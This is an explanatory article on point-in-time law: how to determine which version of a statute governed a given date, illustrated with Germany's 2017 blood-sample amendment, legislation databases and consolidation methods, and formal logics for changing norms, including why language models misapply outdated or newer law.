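# Which Law Was in Force, and When: Point-in-Time Law in AI Systems and the Problem of Outdated Training Data

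## What does it mean for a law to be in force at a given moment?

Point-in-time law is the law as it stood on a stated date. Legislatures constantly amend and repeal statutes, while courts and lawyers mostly deal with past events, so the text that decides a matter may have been changed or repealed years ago. A version of a provision is its wording between one change and the next, and anyone answering a legal question must first determine which version governs. Lawyers have always had to do this, but it has become a problem for artificial intelligence because people now put legal questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and these models learn the law from text that stops at some date.

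Section 81a of the German Code of Criminal Procedure allows a physician to take blood from an accused person without that person's consent, but who may order the sample depends on which version of the section is in force. Until August 2017, a judge had to order it unless delay would endanger the result, in which case prosecutors and the police officers working for them could do so. Lower Saxony summarised the rule this way in the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2010), an early attempt to change it in the chamber that represents the German states. Since 24 August 2017, the police have been able to order blood samples themselves when they suspect certain traffic offences.

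### The life of a provision

The old rule had caused trouble for a decade. Böger and Gellenbeck (2023), in *Der Richtervorbehalt bei der körperlichen Untersuchung*, recount that until about 2007 the police disregarded it, arguing that alcohol breaks down in the blood while an officer waits for a judge. Then the courts stopped tolerating this, and officers had to at least try to reach a judge and record the calls in the file. But there was usually no judge on call between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m., the main hours for such samples. Many officers relied instead on the driver's consent, which the defence could later challenge.

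In February 2017 the federal government introduced a bill. According to the explanation printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, a judge who decides in a hurry, based on an officer's telephone report, can hardly examine the matter in depth. Böger and Gellenbeck report that most lawyers thought the change constitutional, since the German constitution requires a judge's order for detention and for searches of homes, but not for blood samples.

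The Bundestag passed the act on 22 June 2017, according to the traffic-law periodical Verkehrsjurist (2017). The Bundesrat agreed in July, and the criminal-policy journal KriPoZ (2017) then listed the act among those awaiting the Federal President's signature. The act is dated 17 August, was published in the Federal Law Gazette, and took effect on 24 August. Police therefore could not rely on the new rule for two months after the Bundestag's vote, although its text was already public.

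Those steps follow a general pattern. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (De Martim, 2026), a paper from Brazil's Federal Senate on legal search systems, lists the formal events in the life of a norm: enactment, publication, a possible waiting period between publication and legal effect (*vacatio legis*), the validity interval during which the norm has effect, and termination. The waiting period can be long, and it can differ between parts of the same act. In an example from KriPoZ, Article 7 of the German act that adapted national law to the EU's data protection rules took effect on 6 July 2017, while the act's other articles all took effect on 25 May 2018. A question about when that act came into force therefore has to name an article.

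An amending act typically states only the new words, as de Martim notes, and somebody has to work them into the old text to produce the consolidated text. When the legislature amended section 81a, it kept the first sentence of paragraph 2, which requires a judge's order except in urgent cases, and added a second. Under the new sentence, the police need no judicial order for a blood sample where certain facts point to drunk driving under section 316 of the Criminal Code, or to specified forms of endangering traffic under sections 315a and 315c. A parallel change in the act on regulatory offences covered the lesser drink and drug violations that carry a fine. The old rule otherwise survived, so an officer who may order a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver still needs a judge's order, in principle, to look under another suspect's pullover for a scratch. This inconsistency prompted Böger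 and Gellenbeck to write.

A version's validity interval ends when the next version begins or when the provision stops having effect. The plainest way for a provision to end is express repeal, such as the abolition of Germany's lèse-majesté offence, which the Bundesrat approved in July 2017. De Martim adds the expiry of a temporary statute, suspension, a declaration of invalidity, and tacit repeal, where a later law displaces an earlier one without naming it. Tacit repeal is hard to record in a list of versions because no official act supplies the end date, so lawyers have to infer it.

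### In force and applicable

Suppose a version of a provision takes effect on day *s* and ends on day *e*. It is in force on day *t* if *s* ≤ *t* < *e*. Given a reliable list of versions, finding the one in force on a particular day is a calendar look-up. For example, the version of section 81a without the traffic exception was in force on 3 March 2017, and the version with it was in force on 3 March 2018, regardless of the case being considered.

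The applicable version of a law is the one that governs a particular set of facts, and it may have gone out of force long before anyone asks about them. The European Legislation Identifier, an EU standard for describing legislation, uses the term slightly differently. It records a "date of applicability" separately from the date of entry into force, because a norm can join the legal order on one day and produce its effects from another. That date is the same for everyone, whereas the version that governs a given dispute depends on the case and can't be determined from a database field alone.

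*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a study of how language models answer questions about German statutes, uses section 81a as a test case. On 3 March 2017, a police officer stops a motorist who smells strongly of alcohol and slurs his speech, and orders a blood sample. An investigating judge is on duty and within reach, but the officer deliberately does not call because he believes he may order samples himself in traffic cases. The order is unlawful because only a judge may give it, nothing suggests that a call would endanger the result, and the exception for traffic offences does not yet exist. If the stop took place in September 2017 on the same facts, the order would be lawful. Someone who applies today's text of section 81a to the March case will therefore get it wrong, even if they quote the text accurately.

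### When it happened, when a court decides, when someone asks

A legal question can involve three dates. In the motorist's case, the events happened in March 2017, a court might have ruled in November 2017, and a student might ask a chatbot about it in 2026. The first step is to work out which of these is the reference date, meaning the date for which the law must be determined.

The reference date is usually the date of the events. Lawyers call this principle non-retroactivity, and it exists because a rule of conduct can guide only people who act after it is made. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, give the example of a guarantee made in 2016 and judged in 2023. China's Civil Code took effect in 2021, but the older statutes can still govern the guarantee. The date on which someone asks matters least, because it is the reference date only when the question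 concerns the present, such as whether the police may order a sample tonight.

In Germany, the principle has constitutional rank in criminal law. Article 103(2) of the Basic Law permits punishment only if a statute made the act punishable before the person committed it. But if the law becomes milder between the act and the judgment, section 2(3) of the Criminal Code requires the court to apply the mildest version. The court then has to compare versions to find the one that treats the accused best, and cannot rely on the text from a single date.

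The blood-sample rule produced a case of this kind, with a police officer as the suspect. In BVerfG's *2 BvR 2630/18* (2019), a decision of the Federal Constitutional Court, a driver stopped on 6 April 2017 admitted to having smoked a joint two days earlier, and his urine tested positive. The officer ordered a blood sample against the driver's will without trying to reach a judge or a prosecutor. The driver then accused the officer of causing bodily harm in office. Under the law applicable in April, the officer needed a judge's order unless the matter was truly urgent. By the time the Higher Regional Court in Bamberg ruled in November 2018, the parallel change for regulatory offences had removed the need for a judge, and that court held that the officer could rely on the newer, milder rule and go unpunished. The driver objected that the state could escape claims for damages by abolishing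 the rules it had broken. The Constitutional Court declined to take up his complaint. It found the application of the milder law unobjectionable and pointed out that criminal law and the law of state liability are independent regimes with different purposes. The decision not to punish the officer therefore doesn't settle whether the driver can claim compensation.

Procedural law is the other large exception, since courts generally apply the procedural rules in force on the date of the decision. Putzke and Putzke's *Geltung des Rückwirkungsverbots bei Verfahrensverstößen* discusses a driver whose blood was taken on 11 December 2016 and showed an alcohol concentration of 1.26 per mille. She had agreed to the sample but then kept pulling her arm away, so her consent was doubtful, and no judge or prosecutor had ordered the test. She argued that the court could not use the result. By the time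 the Higher Regional Court in Rostock decided on 3 November 2017, section 81a had changed. The court rejected her argument without settling whether the police had broken the old rule, because changes in procedure apply from their first day to proceedings already under way, unless the legislature provides otherwise.

A forced blood sample is a serious intrusion, and critics of the ruling hold that the legislature must authorise such an intrusion before it happens. In their view, the Rostock court let a later statute cure an earlier breach. Putzke and Putzke concede that this objection has force but side with the court, because Article 103(2) concerns whether an act is punishable, and section 81a does not affect whether drunk driving is a crime. IWW's *Wegfall des Richtervorbehalts*, a note for practising lawyers, records that the Bamberg court and Bavaria's highest administrative court reached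 the same result on older blood samples.

These rulings complicate the test case of March 2017, because different questions about the same blood test can call for different versions of the law. The order was unlawful on the day, whenever the question is asked. But whether a court may use the blood result can depend on whether it decides before or after 24 August, and whether it may punish the officer depends on the mildest version of the law.

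A legislature can settle much of this with a transitional provision, a rule stating which version governs matters that began before a change and continue after it. The German parliament wrote none for the new sentence in section 81a. Putzke and Putzke think the omission was deliberate, since the drafters must have known that procedural changes apply immediately by default. China does have such rules for its Civil Code, in a 2020 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court on when the code applies. Huang and colleagues cite it for two exceptions to non-retroactivity. Newer provisions may apply to earlier events to fill a gap in the old law or to protect the parties' rights better. Someone still has to judge whether the old law had a gap and which rule protects the parties better.

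### What a language model brings to the question

Lawyers already ask AI such questions. Prior and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of 558 Bavarian attorneys. Among those who said they used AI tools or planned to, 73.1% named legal research as a use.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The parameters contain whatever the model has learned about section 81a, blended from statutes, commentaries, judgments and web pages of many different years. They do not include a dated list of versions. The parameters stop changing when training ends, and the training cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. The parameters do not reflect an amendment made a month later.

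Retrieval is the standard way around this. Before the model answers, a search component fetches documents from a database or the web and places them in the prompt, the text the model works from. Developers can keep the system current by updating the documents, without retraining the model. But retrieval reliably provides text of the right date only if the search is designed to find it. De Martim points out that the common method ranks passages by how similar they are in meaning to the question, whereas validity depends on formal legal events. For example, both versions of Section 81a, paragraph 2, open with the same sentence about the judge, so similarity does little to identify which version applies to a stop in March 2017.

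Models can therefore make two kinds of error. Post-cutoff staleness is applying a superseded rule because the law changed after the training cutoff. A model whose training data ended in the spring of 2017, asked about a traffic stop in 2018, would wrongly answer that a judge's order was required. Newer-law bias, which Prior and colleagues call recency bias, is applying a later version where an earlier one governs. A model trained in 2025 was very probably trained on both versions of section 81a, so if it answers that the police were within their rights in the case of the motorist from March 2017, a missing fact is unlikely to be the reason. Retrieving today's text corrects the stale answer about 2018 but gives the model the wrong version for the March 2017 case.

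## How do legislation databases recover the text of a law on a past date?

To decide the motorist's case, a court or a chatbot needs the wording of section 81a as it stood in March 2017. Because amending acts contain only the changes to a law, de Martim treats recovering past text as a chain of operations. Someone has to identify which amendments changed which provisions and on which dates, then apply them one after another.

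This work is called consolidation, and most legislation databases consist largely of consolidated texts. According to *Consolidation*, a help page on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, consolidation strictly follows the instructions in the amending act and does not change the content.

### Rebuilding a section step by step

In an invented example, a Street Markets Act takes effect on 1 January 2010. Section 5(1) reads "A trader must apply for a licence at least 30 days before the market", and section 5(2) sets a fee of 50 euros. Parliament then amends section 5(1) twice. The first amendment, in an act of 2014, takes effect on 1 July 2014 and reads "In section 5(1), replace '30 days' with '14 days'." The second, in an act of 2018, takes effect on 1 January 2019 and reads "In section 5(1), after '14 days' insert 'or, for a food stall, 28 days'."

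An editor or a program can recover the section for any date as follows:

1. Start from a text known to be right on some day, usually the act as first published.
2. Collect every later instruction that touches the section. For each one, note the place, the operation (insert, replace or delete) and the day it takes effect.
3. Sort the instructions by the day they take effect. Sorting by publication date can go wrong, because a legislature may pass one change with a long waiting period and a later one that takes effect first.
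4. Apply the first instruction. End the old version's validity interval on that day and begin the new version's interval on the same day. Then apply the next instruction to the new text, and so on.
5. For the reference date *t*, choose the version that passes the test for being in force, *s* ≤ *t* < *e*.

For the invented section, this gives three versions:

| Version | Time limit in subsection 1 | Validity interval |
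|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | [1 January 2010, 1 July 2014) |
| 2 | 14 days | [1 July 2014, 1 January 2019) |
| 3 | 14 days or, for a food stall, 28 days | [1 January 2019, no end yet) |

The square bracket includes the first date and the round bracket excludes the second, so the intervals are half-open. If the reference date is 1 July 2014, version 1 does not apply because its interval ends on that date and excludes it. Version 3 has not begun, so version 2 applies and the time limit is 14 days. Every day from 2010 onwards belongs to exactly one version, including the days on which the text changes.

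Some databases record the last day of validity instead. In *ch pit* (2026), a dataset of questions about past versions of Swiss law, one version of Article 16 of the act on insurance contracts ends on 31 December 2021 and the next starts on 1 January 2022. This works equally well as long as the software applies the right convention. A program that treated the Swiss end date as excluded would find no version for 31 December 2021, the date used in one of the dataset's questions.

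The order of the steps matters too, because the 2018 instruction refers to the words "14 days", which the 2014 act put in the section. An editor who had overlooked the 2014 act would not find those words and would notice the mistake. But if the 2018 act had only raised the fee in subsection 2, the editor could have applied it without trouble, and the outdated 30-day limit would have stayed in every later version. A missing amendment can therefore produce a consolidated text that looks normal.

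Legislation also contains amendments to amendments, so one correction can need different dates in different laws. EUR-Lex's *Consolidation methodology* gives the example of a 2017 regulation that corrected another 2017 regulation, which amended the EU's 2008 vehicle emission rules. The correction counts from 27 July 2017 in the text of the amending regulation, but only from 1 September 2019 in the emission rules, because the amendment it corrected started on that date.

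### Naming a law and naming its wording

To store all these versions, a database has to distinguish a law from its wording on a particular day. Most systems borrow this distinction from library science. A work is the law that persists as its wording changes, such as the Brazilian Constitution of 1988, and an expression is one wording of it in one language. A manifestation is that wording in a particular format, such as a PDF, and an item is a single copy. "Section 81a" refers to part of a work, while "section 81a in German, as it stood on 3 March 2017" refers to part of a dated expression. Many citations identify only the work, so the reader has to figure out the date.

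The document standard Akoma Ntoso follows this scheme. It defines a set of tags for XML, a text format that uses tags to mark the parts of a document. Tags can identify each article or paragraph, so a record of an amendment can point to the exact provision changed and the act that changed it. The standard has separate tags for the changes an act makes to other laws and the changes made to the act itself.

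Amendment records make a change traceable in principle, but de Martim (2025), in *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms*, points out that these records are notes inside documents and that publishers typically store each past state of a law as a separate consolidated document. The history of a single article must then be pieced together from separate files. He proposes legal graphs in which each amendment is a separate event.

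The European Legislation Identifier (ELI) gives each law a structured web address and a common set of descriptive fields, so that laws are named and described consistently across countries. The form of the address can determine which version of the law a reader sees. In an example from EUR-Lex's *Frequently asked questions* (2018), an address ending with the number of a 2009 decision leads to the most recent consolidated version. Adding "oj" to the end leads instead to the text in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The shorter link will therefore show different text after the next amendment.

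EUR-Lex also gives consolidated texts their own numbers, which include a date. For example, 02009L0156-20161018 identifies a 2009 directive with the amendments that applied from 18 October 2016. The leading zero marks it as a consolidated text, whereas the original directive's number begins with a 3.

### Entry into force and applicability

De Martim illustrates why ELI separates the date a law enters into force from the date it starts to apply, using a tax statute that is published and in force in October but applies only to taxable events from the following January. A database that records both dates can show that the statute was in force in November but did not govern a sale made that month.

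A consolidated text on EUR-Lex has only one start date. Editors use the date of application if the amending act contains one, and the date of entry into force otherwise. An EU amendment with the same timing as the tax statute would therefore produce a new version dated January. A reader who looked up November would get the right text for a November sale, but could not tell from the version dates alone that a new rule had already entered into force.

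For directives, which are EU laws that member states carry out through their own legislation, the date the editors choose can depend on the wording. If a directive requires member states to apply measures "from" a certain date, the editors generally use that date. If it requires them to do so "by" a certain date at the latest, the editors use the date of entry into force. These rules are sensible editorial choices, but another publisher could assign a different date to the same amendment without being wrong.

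### Whole copies or separate provisions

A database can store a complete copy of a statute, called a snapshot, each time any part of it changes. Looking up the text for a given date is then simple, because one file contains the whole statute and a person can read it from beginning to end. The drawback is repetition. If parliament amends a 200-section statute 50 times, changing two sections each time, the database ends up with 51 copies, including the original, and 10,200 section texts, almost all of them duplicates. To find out when one section changed, someone has to compare the copies.

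A database can instead version each section or paragraph separately, storing its successive wordings and the period when each was valid. The same statute then needs only 300 section texts (200 originals and 100 replacements). To show the whole statute on a given date, the database combines the versions of each section that were valid on that date.

This approach makes the history of a provision easy to read. De Martim uses Article 6 of the Brazilian Constitution, which lists social rights, as an example. On 14 February 2000, Constitutional Amendment 26 added the word "housing" to the article's opening clause. That clause received a new version linked to the old one, while the provisions the amendment didn't change kept their existing versions. Brazil has amended its constitution more than a hundred times, so this saves a good deal of searching.

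However, someone has to identify each of those small changes, and de Martim concedes that extracting them reliably from ordinary legislative prose is hard in practice. Snapshots require less detail about individual changes, so they are easier to use when editors already produce consolidated documents.

EUR-Lex lists dated consolidated versions of each act, while Légifrance, the French government's legal portal, identifies individual articles. According to *CID, consolidation and versioning*, part of the documentation for the independent software library pylegifrance, each version of an article has its own identifier, and a common identifier connects them all. *Légifrance modernisé guide de prise en main rapide* (2021), from DILA, the office that runs the portal, describes ChronoLégi, a function that shows how codes and articles have changed and lets readers compare versions of an article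 paragraph by paragraph.

On legislation.gov.uk, the British government's site, readers can likewise open a single section as it stood on a past date. For example, the page for section 329 of the *Highways Act 1980* as at 1 November 1991 has a notice that another version replaced it on 16 May 1992.

The British site also has to handle statutes whose text differs from place to place. According to the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the site's editors create parallel versions when an amendment replaces text for only part of the United Kingdom. If the change affects only Wales, the old wording continues elsewhere, and the two versions have the same start date. The lookup therefore needs a place as well as a date.

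### How far back the records go

A reconstruction needs a reliable starting text, and for British acts the site's editors took it from earlier printed editions. For most of the older acts, they used *Statutes in Force*, an official loose-leaf edition last revised to 1 February 1991. The starting date for Northern Ireland's legislation is 1 January 2006. The site has no version history before these dates, according to *Limitations*, a page about its data interface.

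Even the starting text can be missing earlier amendments. According to a note on the site's page for *Schedule 5 Annual Rates of Duty on Goods Vehicles*, *Statutes in Force* did not reproduce the schedule, so the editors used the text as originally enacted. With some exceptions, that text does not reflect amendments made before February 1991. The site's first version of the schedule may therefore already have been out of date.

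Coverage is less complete for secondary legislation, the rules that ministers and other bodies make under powers granted by an act. As of June 2026, British editors had brought statutory instruments made since 2014 up to date, along with Northern Ireland's rules made since 2011 and selected older items. But they may not create historical versions of instruments from before 2018 that have since been entirely revoked, even though someone investigating an old accident or benefit claim may need them.

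In Canada, how far back the coverage goes depends on the jurisdiction. KPU's *CanLII Point-in-Time Search*, a university library guide to the Canadian Legal Information Institute's free service, lists coverage of federal statutes since 2003 and federal regulations since 2006. For British Columbia, coverage of both begins in 2009.

Under its published method, EUR-Lex does not consolidate short-lived acts, such as those for the day-to-day management of agricultural markets, or acts whose sole purpose is to amend others. An act that has never been amended also has no consolidated version, because there are no amendments to incorporate. EUR-Lex warns that a search limited to consolidated texts will miss such an act, even though its original text may still be in force.

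The United States has separate systems for statutes and regulations. The United States Code arranges the general and permanent federal statutes by subject, while the eCFR is a continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. The eCFR's dated views go back only to January 2017, so a researcher who needs the regulations in force in 2012 must use the yearly printed editions or the Federal Register, the gazette in which agencies publish their rules.

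Official gazettes go back further than most of these databases. According to the EU Publications Office's *European Forum of Official Gazettes*, Légifrance offers France's *Journal officiel* from 1869 as PDF files. EUR-Lex has scanned issues of the European gazette from 1952. Lawyers can therefore often rebuild older versions of a law, but they have to consolidate the amendments themselves.

### Which text counts in court

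Consolidated texts generally have less authority than the acts from which editors assemble them. EUR-Lex provides its consolidated versions for documentation only, and they have no legal effect. In an answer to a parliamentary question, available from the Assemblée nationale, the French government explained that a consolidated text makes the law more accessible but has no legal value in litigation, where only the successive amending texts in the authenticated electronic gazette count. The government therefore argued that people shouldn't overstate the significance of consolidation errors. It is right about legal authority, but errors still matter in practice because people mostly read the consolidated text.

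The British site is the official place of publication for new legislation, but its staff describe their work on revised texts as purely editorial. CanLII is a non-profit founded by Canada's law societies, and its copies are not an official edition.

American practice is less uniform. Congress has enacted some titles of the United States Code as law in their own right, and their text is legal evidence of the law. The remaining titles are only prima facie evidence, so the original acts prevail if the two differ. The eCFR is not an official legal edition of the regulations it contains.

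### How long an amendment takes to appear

British editors aim to work amendments into the text within three months of the day they take effect, and they say that most take much less time. Until then, a message on the page lists the outstanding changes. This list is also delayed, because the editors typically need four to eight weeks to prepare the entries for new legislation, and longer for very large acts. A provision can therefore look up to date in the first weeks after an amendment, before the editors have updated either the text or the message.

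The site also omits the warnings when a reader asks for a past date. According to its page for the *Vehicle Excise and Registration Act 1994* as at 19 July 2007, outstanding changes are visible only with the latest version or a version not yet in force. If an amendment took effect on 1 March and the editors have not yet applied it, someone who asks in April for the text on 15 March could get the old wording without any warning. The site's data files mark known outstanding effects, but a developer who stores only the text would lose this information.

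The French service has a shorter deadline of one working day, or normally up to three, according to the Publications Office of the EU. The EU consolidates its own acts immediately after an amending act appears, according to the Office's page *Official Journal of the European Union*. Parts of that page date from 2009, though, and delays still occur. In its notes for December 2024, EUR-Lex (2024) announced a new warning for acts that have been amended but do not yet have a consolidated version. In the United States, federal editors update the eCFR daily.

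France has also been planning a tool that uses artificial intelligence to consolidate texts, as part of a programme launched in 2021. This could shorten the work, but if the tool misses an instruction, the result can still read like a complete and correct statute.

### The German gap

Germany offers free access to its current law but no equivalent official history. Gesetze im Internet, the federal government's free website, contains nearly all federal legislation currently in force. The Publications Office lists no deadline for updates to the site and classifies its texts as information only. The official platform of the Federal Law Gazette likewise describes them as current versions and reserves official status for the texts in the gazette. Someone who opens section 81a on Gesetze im Internet will find the traffic exception, which didn't exist in March 2017.

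Prior and colleagues needed old versions of six German statutes for their study, including the Civil Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure and the Income Tax Act. Germany had no public, legally authoritative database of historical consolidated statutes in machine-readable form, so they used buzer.de. This privately operated site publishes unofficial consolidated versions of federal law with the dates they were in force.

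Their test of whether language models know the right version of a law therefore relies on a private record of what that version was. Legal experts reviewed every question before the researchers used it, but a wrong date on buzer.de could still have ended up in the questions if no reviewer noticed it. The dates couldn't be checked automatically against an official history because no machine-readable one existed.

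Swiss law requires the federal government's publication platform to offer texts, in principle, in a machine-readable form that lets people retrieve the current version and all earlier ones.

Germany is building a system called NeuRIS to replace its existing legal portals. *New Legal Information Portal*, by the federal government's software unit DigitalService, explains that the government currently publishes its free legal information on three websites. Work on NeuRIS began in 2022, and DigitalService's *NeuRIS* reports that the team released a test version with documentation for programmers in April 2025. The public test was still running in September 2026, when the digital industry association Bitkom published *Open Data in der Justiz*. Bitkom welcomed the project but noted that it covers only federal legal information, not state law.

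### What a correct lookup guarantees

If a database has a complete list of textual amendments with the right dates, it can return the exact wording of a law for any day it covers, and it will return the same wording each time. Readers can also trace the wording back to the official publication. EUR-Lex marks whether each part of a consolidated text comes from the original act, an amending act, a correction or an accession treaty, and the notes on legislation.gov.uk identify the authority for each textual amendment.

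Lookups for the same past date can still return different texts if the record changes between them. When the EU publishes a correction to an original act, EUR-Lex's editors date it back to that act's publication, so a lookup made after the correction can give a different text from one made before it. To explain the difference, a database must separately store the period when a rule has legal effect (valid time) and the time when the record came to show it (recording time).

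A more serious limit is that law can change while its words stay the same. One act can exclude a group of people from another act, or extend that act to new situations, without altering its text. British editors record such effects in separate notes, so a program that copies only the wording will miss them. A binding court decision can also change how a provision must be read. De Martim argues that software should treat a provision as tacitly repealed only when an authority has recognised the repeal, and should otherwise flag the matter for a lawyer.

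A database can return the text of a law on a given date, but the user has to determine which date applies. In the Rostock case, a good database would have returned the correct wording of section 81a for both the day of the blood test and the day of the ruling, but the court would still have had to decide which version to use.

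## How has research in AI and law represented norms that change over time?

A database of dated texts can show what section 81a required in March 2017, but a rule's legal effects may begin or end on different dates from the rule itself. For example, a driver may still owe damages for a crash after parliament has repealed the rule that made her liable. Researchers in AI and law, a field that builds formal models of legal reasoning, have therefore tried to represent the effects of rules as well as their text, so that a program could work out which rights and duties exist on a given day.

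Legal philosophers had already asked what it means for law to change. In *The Concept of a Legal System* (1970), Joseph Raz used the term "momentary legal system" for all the laws of a system that are valid at one moment. A country's legal system continues as a succession of these sets, much as a statute continues through its versions.

A law can still govern a case after it is no longer part of the legal system. The legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin accounted for this in "Time and Validity" (1982) by giving each norm an external time, when it belongs to the system, and an internal time, when it is applicable.

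Only certain acts can move a legal system from one state to the next. De Martim takes this point from the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who described rules for creating, modifying and repealing other rules, and from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that a legal system changes only through its own recognised operations. On this view, the German police's disregard of section 81a before 2007 did not repeal it. A norm is in force at time *t* only if, by then, a recognised legal event has created or activated it and no later event has ended, suspended or replaced it.

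### Events that begin and end a rule

The event calculus is a logic that derives what is true at a given time from a record of events. In *Time and norms*, Hernandez Marin and Sartor (1999) used it to formalise norms.

Statements that can be true at one time and false at another are called fluents. Examples are "this rule is in force" and "the driver owes damages". The calculus usually has predicates like these:

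- Happens(*e*, *t*): event *e* occurs at time *t*.
- Initiates(*e*, *f*): event *e* makes fluent *f* true.
- Terminates(*e*, *f*): event *e* makes fluent *f* false.
- HoldsAt(*f*, *t*): fluent *f* is true at time *t*.

HoldsAt(*f*, *t*) follows if some event initiated *f* at or before *t* and no event has terminated it since then, up to and including *t*. Textbooks differ on whether a fluent is already true at the moment of the initiating event. In this version it is, which matches half-open validity intervals.

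Suppose a rule on damages takes effect on 1 January. A driver causes a crash on 10 March, the rule's repeal takes effect on 1 June, and the driver pays on 1 July. Does she owe damages on 15 June?

1. The commencement on 1 January initiates the fluent "the rule is in force". Nothing terminates it before 10 March, so the rule is in force on the day of the crash.
2. A crash initiates the fluent "the driver owes damages" if the rule is in force at that time. It is, so the debt begins on 10 March.
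3. The repeal on 1 June terminates "the rule is in force". It doesn't terminate "the driver owes damages", because only payment does that.
4. No payment occurs between 10 March and 15 June, so the driver owes the money on 15 June. On 2 July she does not.

The calculus handles ordinary repeal well because it represents the rule and the debt as separate fluents. However, someone has to specify which events begin and end the effects of every norm, and the record of events has to be complete. If nobody enters the payment, the program will treat the driver as a debtor forever.

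Obligations also differ in kind and may not all start and stop in the same way. In *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus*, Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn point out shortcomings in how the calculus represents obligations and propose an extension to cover the various types.

Retroactive change is harder to represent. Suppose parliament declares in August that the damages rule never had any effect. An editor could delete the rule's commencement from the record, and the program would then give the correct result that the driver never owed anything. But a single timeline keeps only the new account of the past, so the record would no longer show why a court had ordered her to pay in June.

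### Putting a date on every rule

Other researchers started from defeasible logic, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. Legal rules often work this way, since a general rule applies until an exception displaces it. The logic has facts, which are beyond dispute, and three kinds of rule:

- A strict rule (*a* → *b*) always yields its conclusion when its premises are beyond dispute.
- A defeasible rule (*a* ⇒ *b*) yields its conclusion unless something stronger opposes it.
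- A defeater only blocks an opposing conclusion and supports none of its own.

A list of priorities determines which of two conflicting rules is stronger. To prove a conclusion, a program looks for a rule that supports it, then for rules that support the opposite. It then checks whether each opposing rule has an unmet premise or is overridden by a stronger rule. If two rules conflict and neither has priority, neither conclusion follows.

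Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems* (2008), use the water restrictions in South East Queensland in January 2007 to illustrate how priorities between rules can change over time. One rule prohibited residents from watering their gardens. A second allowed it at odd-numbered houses on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays, and a third at even-numbered houses on Wednesdays, Fridays and Sundays. The rules stay the same all week, but their priorities change daily. On Tuesday the permission for odd-numbered houses overrides the prohibition, and on Monday the prohibition overrides both permissions.

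*Temporalised Normative Positions in Defeasible Logic* (2005), by Governatori, Rotolo and Sartor, brought time into this logic, so that every statement has a date. Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues (2005), in *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*, went on to date the rules too. They write a rule as

(*a* : *t* ⇒ *b* : *t′*) : *t″*

which means that if *a* holds at *t*, then *b* holds at *t′*, and that the rule itself is in force at *t″*.

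They also distinguish conclusions that persist from those that last only as long as their conditions hold. For example, the duty to pay damages after a car crash continues until someone pays, while the duty not to speak loudly in a church ends when the visitor leaves.

Governatori and Rotolo work through a hypothetical tax law in which all these dates matter. If a person's taxable income exceeds $100,000 on 31 January, the top marginal rate calculated on 28 February is 50%. The provision is in force from 1 January:

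(Threshold : 31 January ⇒ HighRate : 28 February) : 1 January

An employee receives her last salary payment on 4 January, which takes her over the threshold. She files her tax return on 20 January. The derivation runs as follows:

1. Having passed the threshold is a persistent fact. It holds from 4 January, and so it also holds on 31 January.
2. The rule has been in force since 1 January. Nobody has changed it by 20 January, so it is still in force.
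3. The rule's condition is met and no other rule opposes it. Seen from 20 January, her top rate is 50%.

On 15 February, the legislature lowers the rate to 30%. If the employee files after that date, the same derivation uses the new rule and gives 30%. Only the date of the derivation differs, while her income and the two dates inside the rule stay the same.

These models represent the legislature's act itself with meta-rules, which are rules whose conclusion is another rule. A meta-rule can replace all or part of a provision, cancel it, or add an exception to it. As an example of an exception, Governatori and colleagues imagine an Italian tax rate of 30% that is reduced to 25% for residents of Emilia-Romagna.

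Two changes can also conflict, for instance when one act annuls a provision and another rewrites it. The researchers list twelve such combinations, each of which is a conflict only if both changes apply at the same instant. An editor working on consolidated text also needs to know when each change applies, because the order of two amendments can decide whether the second has anything left to amend.

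All this requires someone to translate law into logic. Governatori and colleagues assume that each rule corresponds to one atomic provision, but note that real provisions have nested parts. The traffic exception in section 81a would need rules for the judge's order, for urgent cases and for each group of offences, and priorities among those rules. The translator would also have to decide what counts as "certain facts" that point to drunk driving, or leave that decision to a person.

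### Abrogation and annulment

When a legislature or court removes a rule, it may or may not cancel the rule's past effects. Abrogation usually applies *ex nunc* ("from now on") and leaves earlier effects in place. Annulment applies *ex tunc* ("from then") and cancels past effects too. The terms vary between legal systems, and the distinction between them is not always sharp.

Governatori and Rotolo imagine a rule in force in 2006 that classes anyone with an annual income below 5,000 euros as needy. Another rule gives needy people the right to live in a council house for free. In 2007 the legislature removes the first rule retroactively and adds two new ones, which lower the income limit to 3,000 euros and allow needy people to get medical aid.

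If the removal is an annulment, someone who earned 4,000 euros and moved into a council house in 2006 was never legally a needy person and never had a right to the house. If it is an abrogation, lawyers may argue that she keeps the house. But her status as a needy person should not carry over into 2007, because it would then entitle her to medical aid, which the legislature meant for people below the new limit. Her right to the house would therefore survive even though the status it depended on does not. According to the legal theory that Governatori and Rotolo cite, abrogation can block at most some past effects, since blocking all of them would amount to annulment.

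#### Why removing a rule is not enough

The simplest program would delete the rule and recalculate. Governatori and Rotolo tested whether this kind of approach could work without dates. They borrowed from belief revision, the theory of how to withdraw a statement from a body of beliefs while keeping the rest consistent.

One method they considered withdraws a conclusion and then builds a new set of rules from the conclusions that remain. For example, a program might contain a rule that people with a high income pay the top tax rate, and a statement that a man called Nino has a high income. The program concludes that Nino pays the top rate. If someone then withdraws the statement about his income, the method leaves a new rule that the top rate applies whatever a person earns, so correcting the evidence in one case changes the tax law for everyone.

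Deleting the rule itself avoids this and works reasonably well for annulment. It fails for abrogation, because the tenant's right to her house disappears along with the rule that supported it. A programmer can add back each conclusion that should survive, but retroactive changes cause a further problem because a change made today has to alter the legal system as it stood last year. There are then two versions of last year's legal system, one from before the change and one from after.

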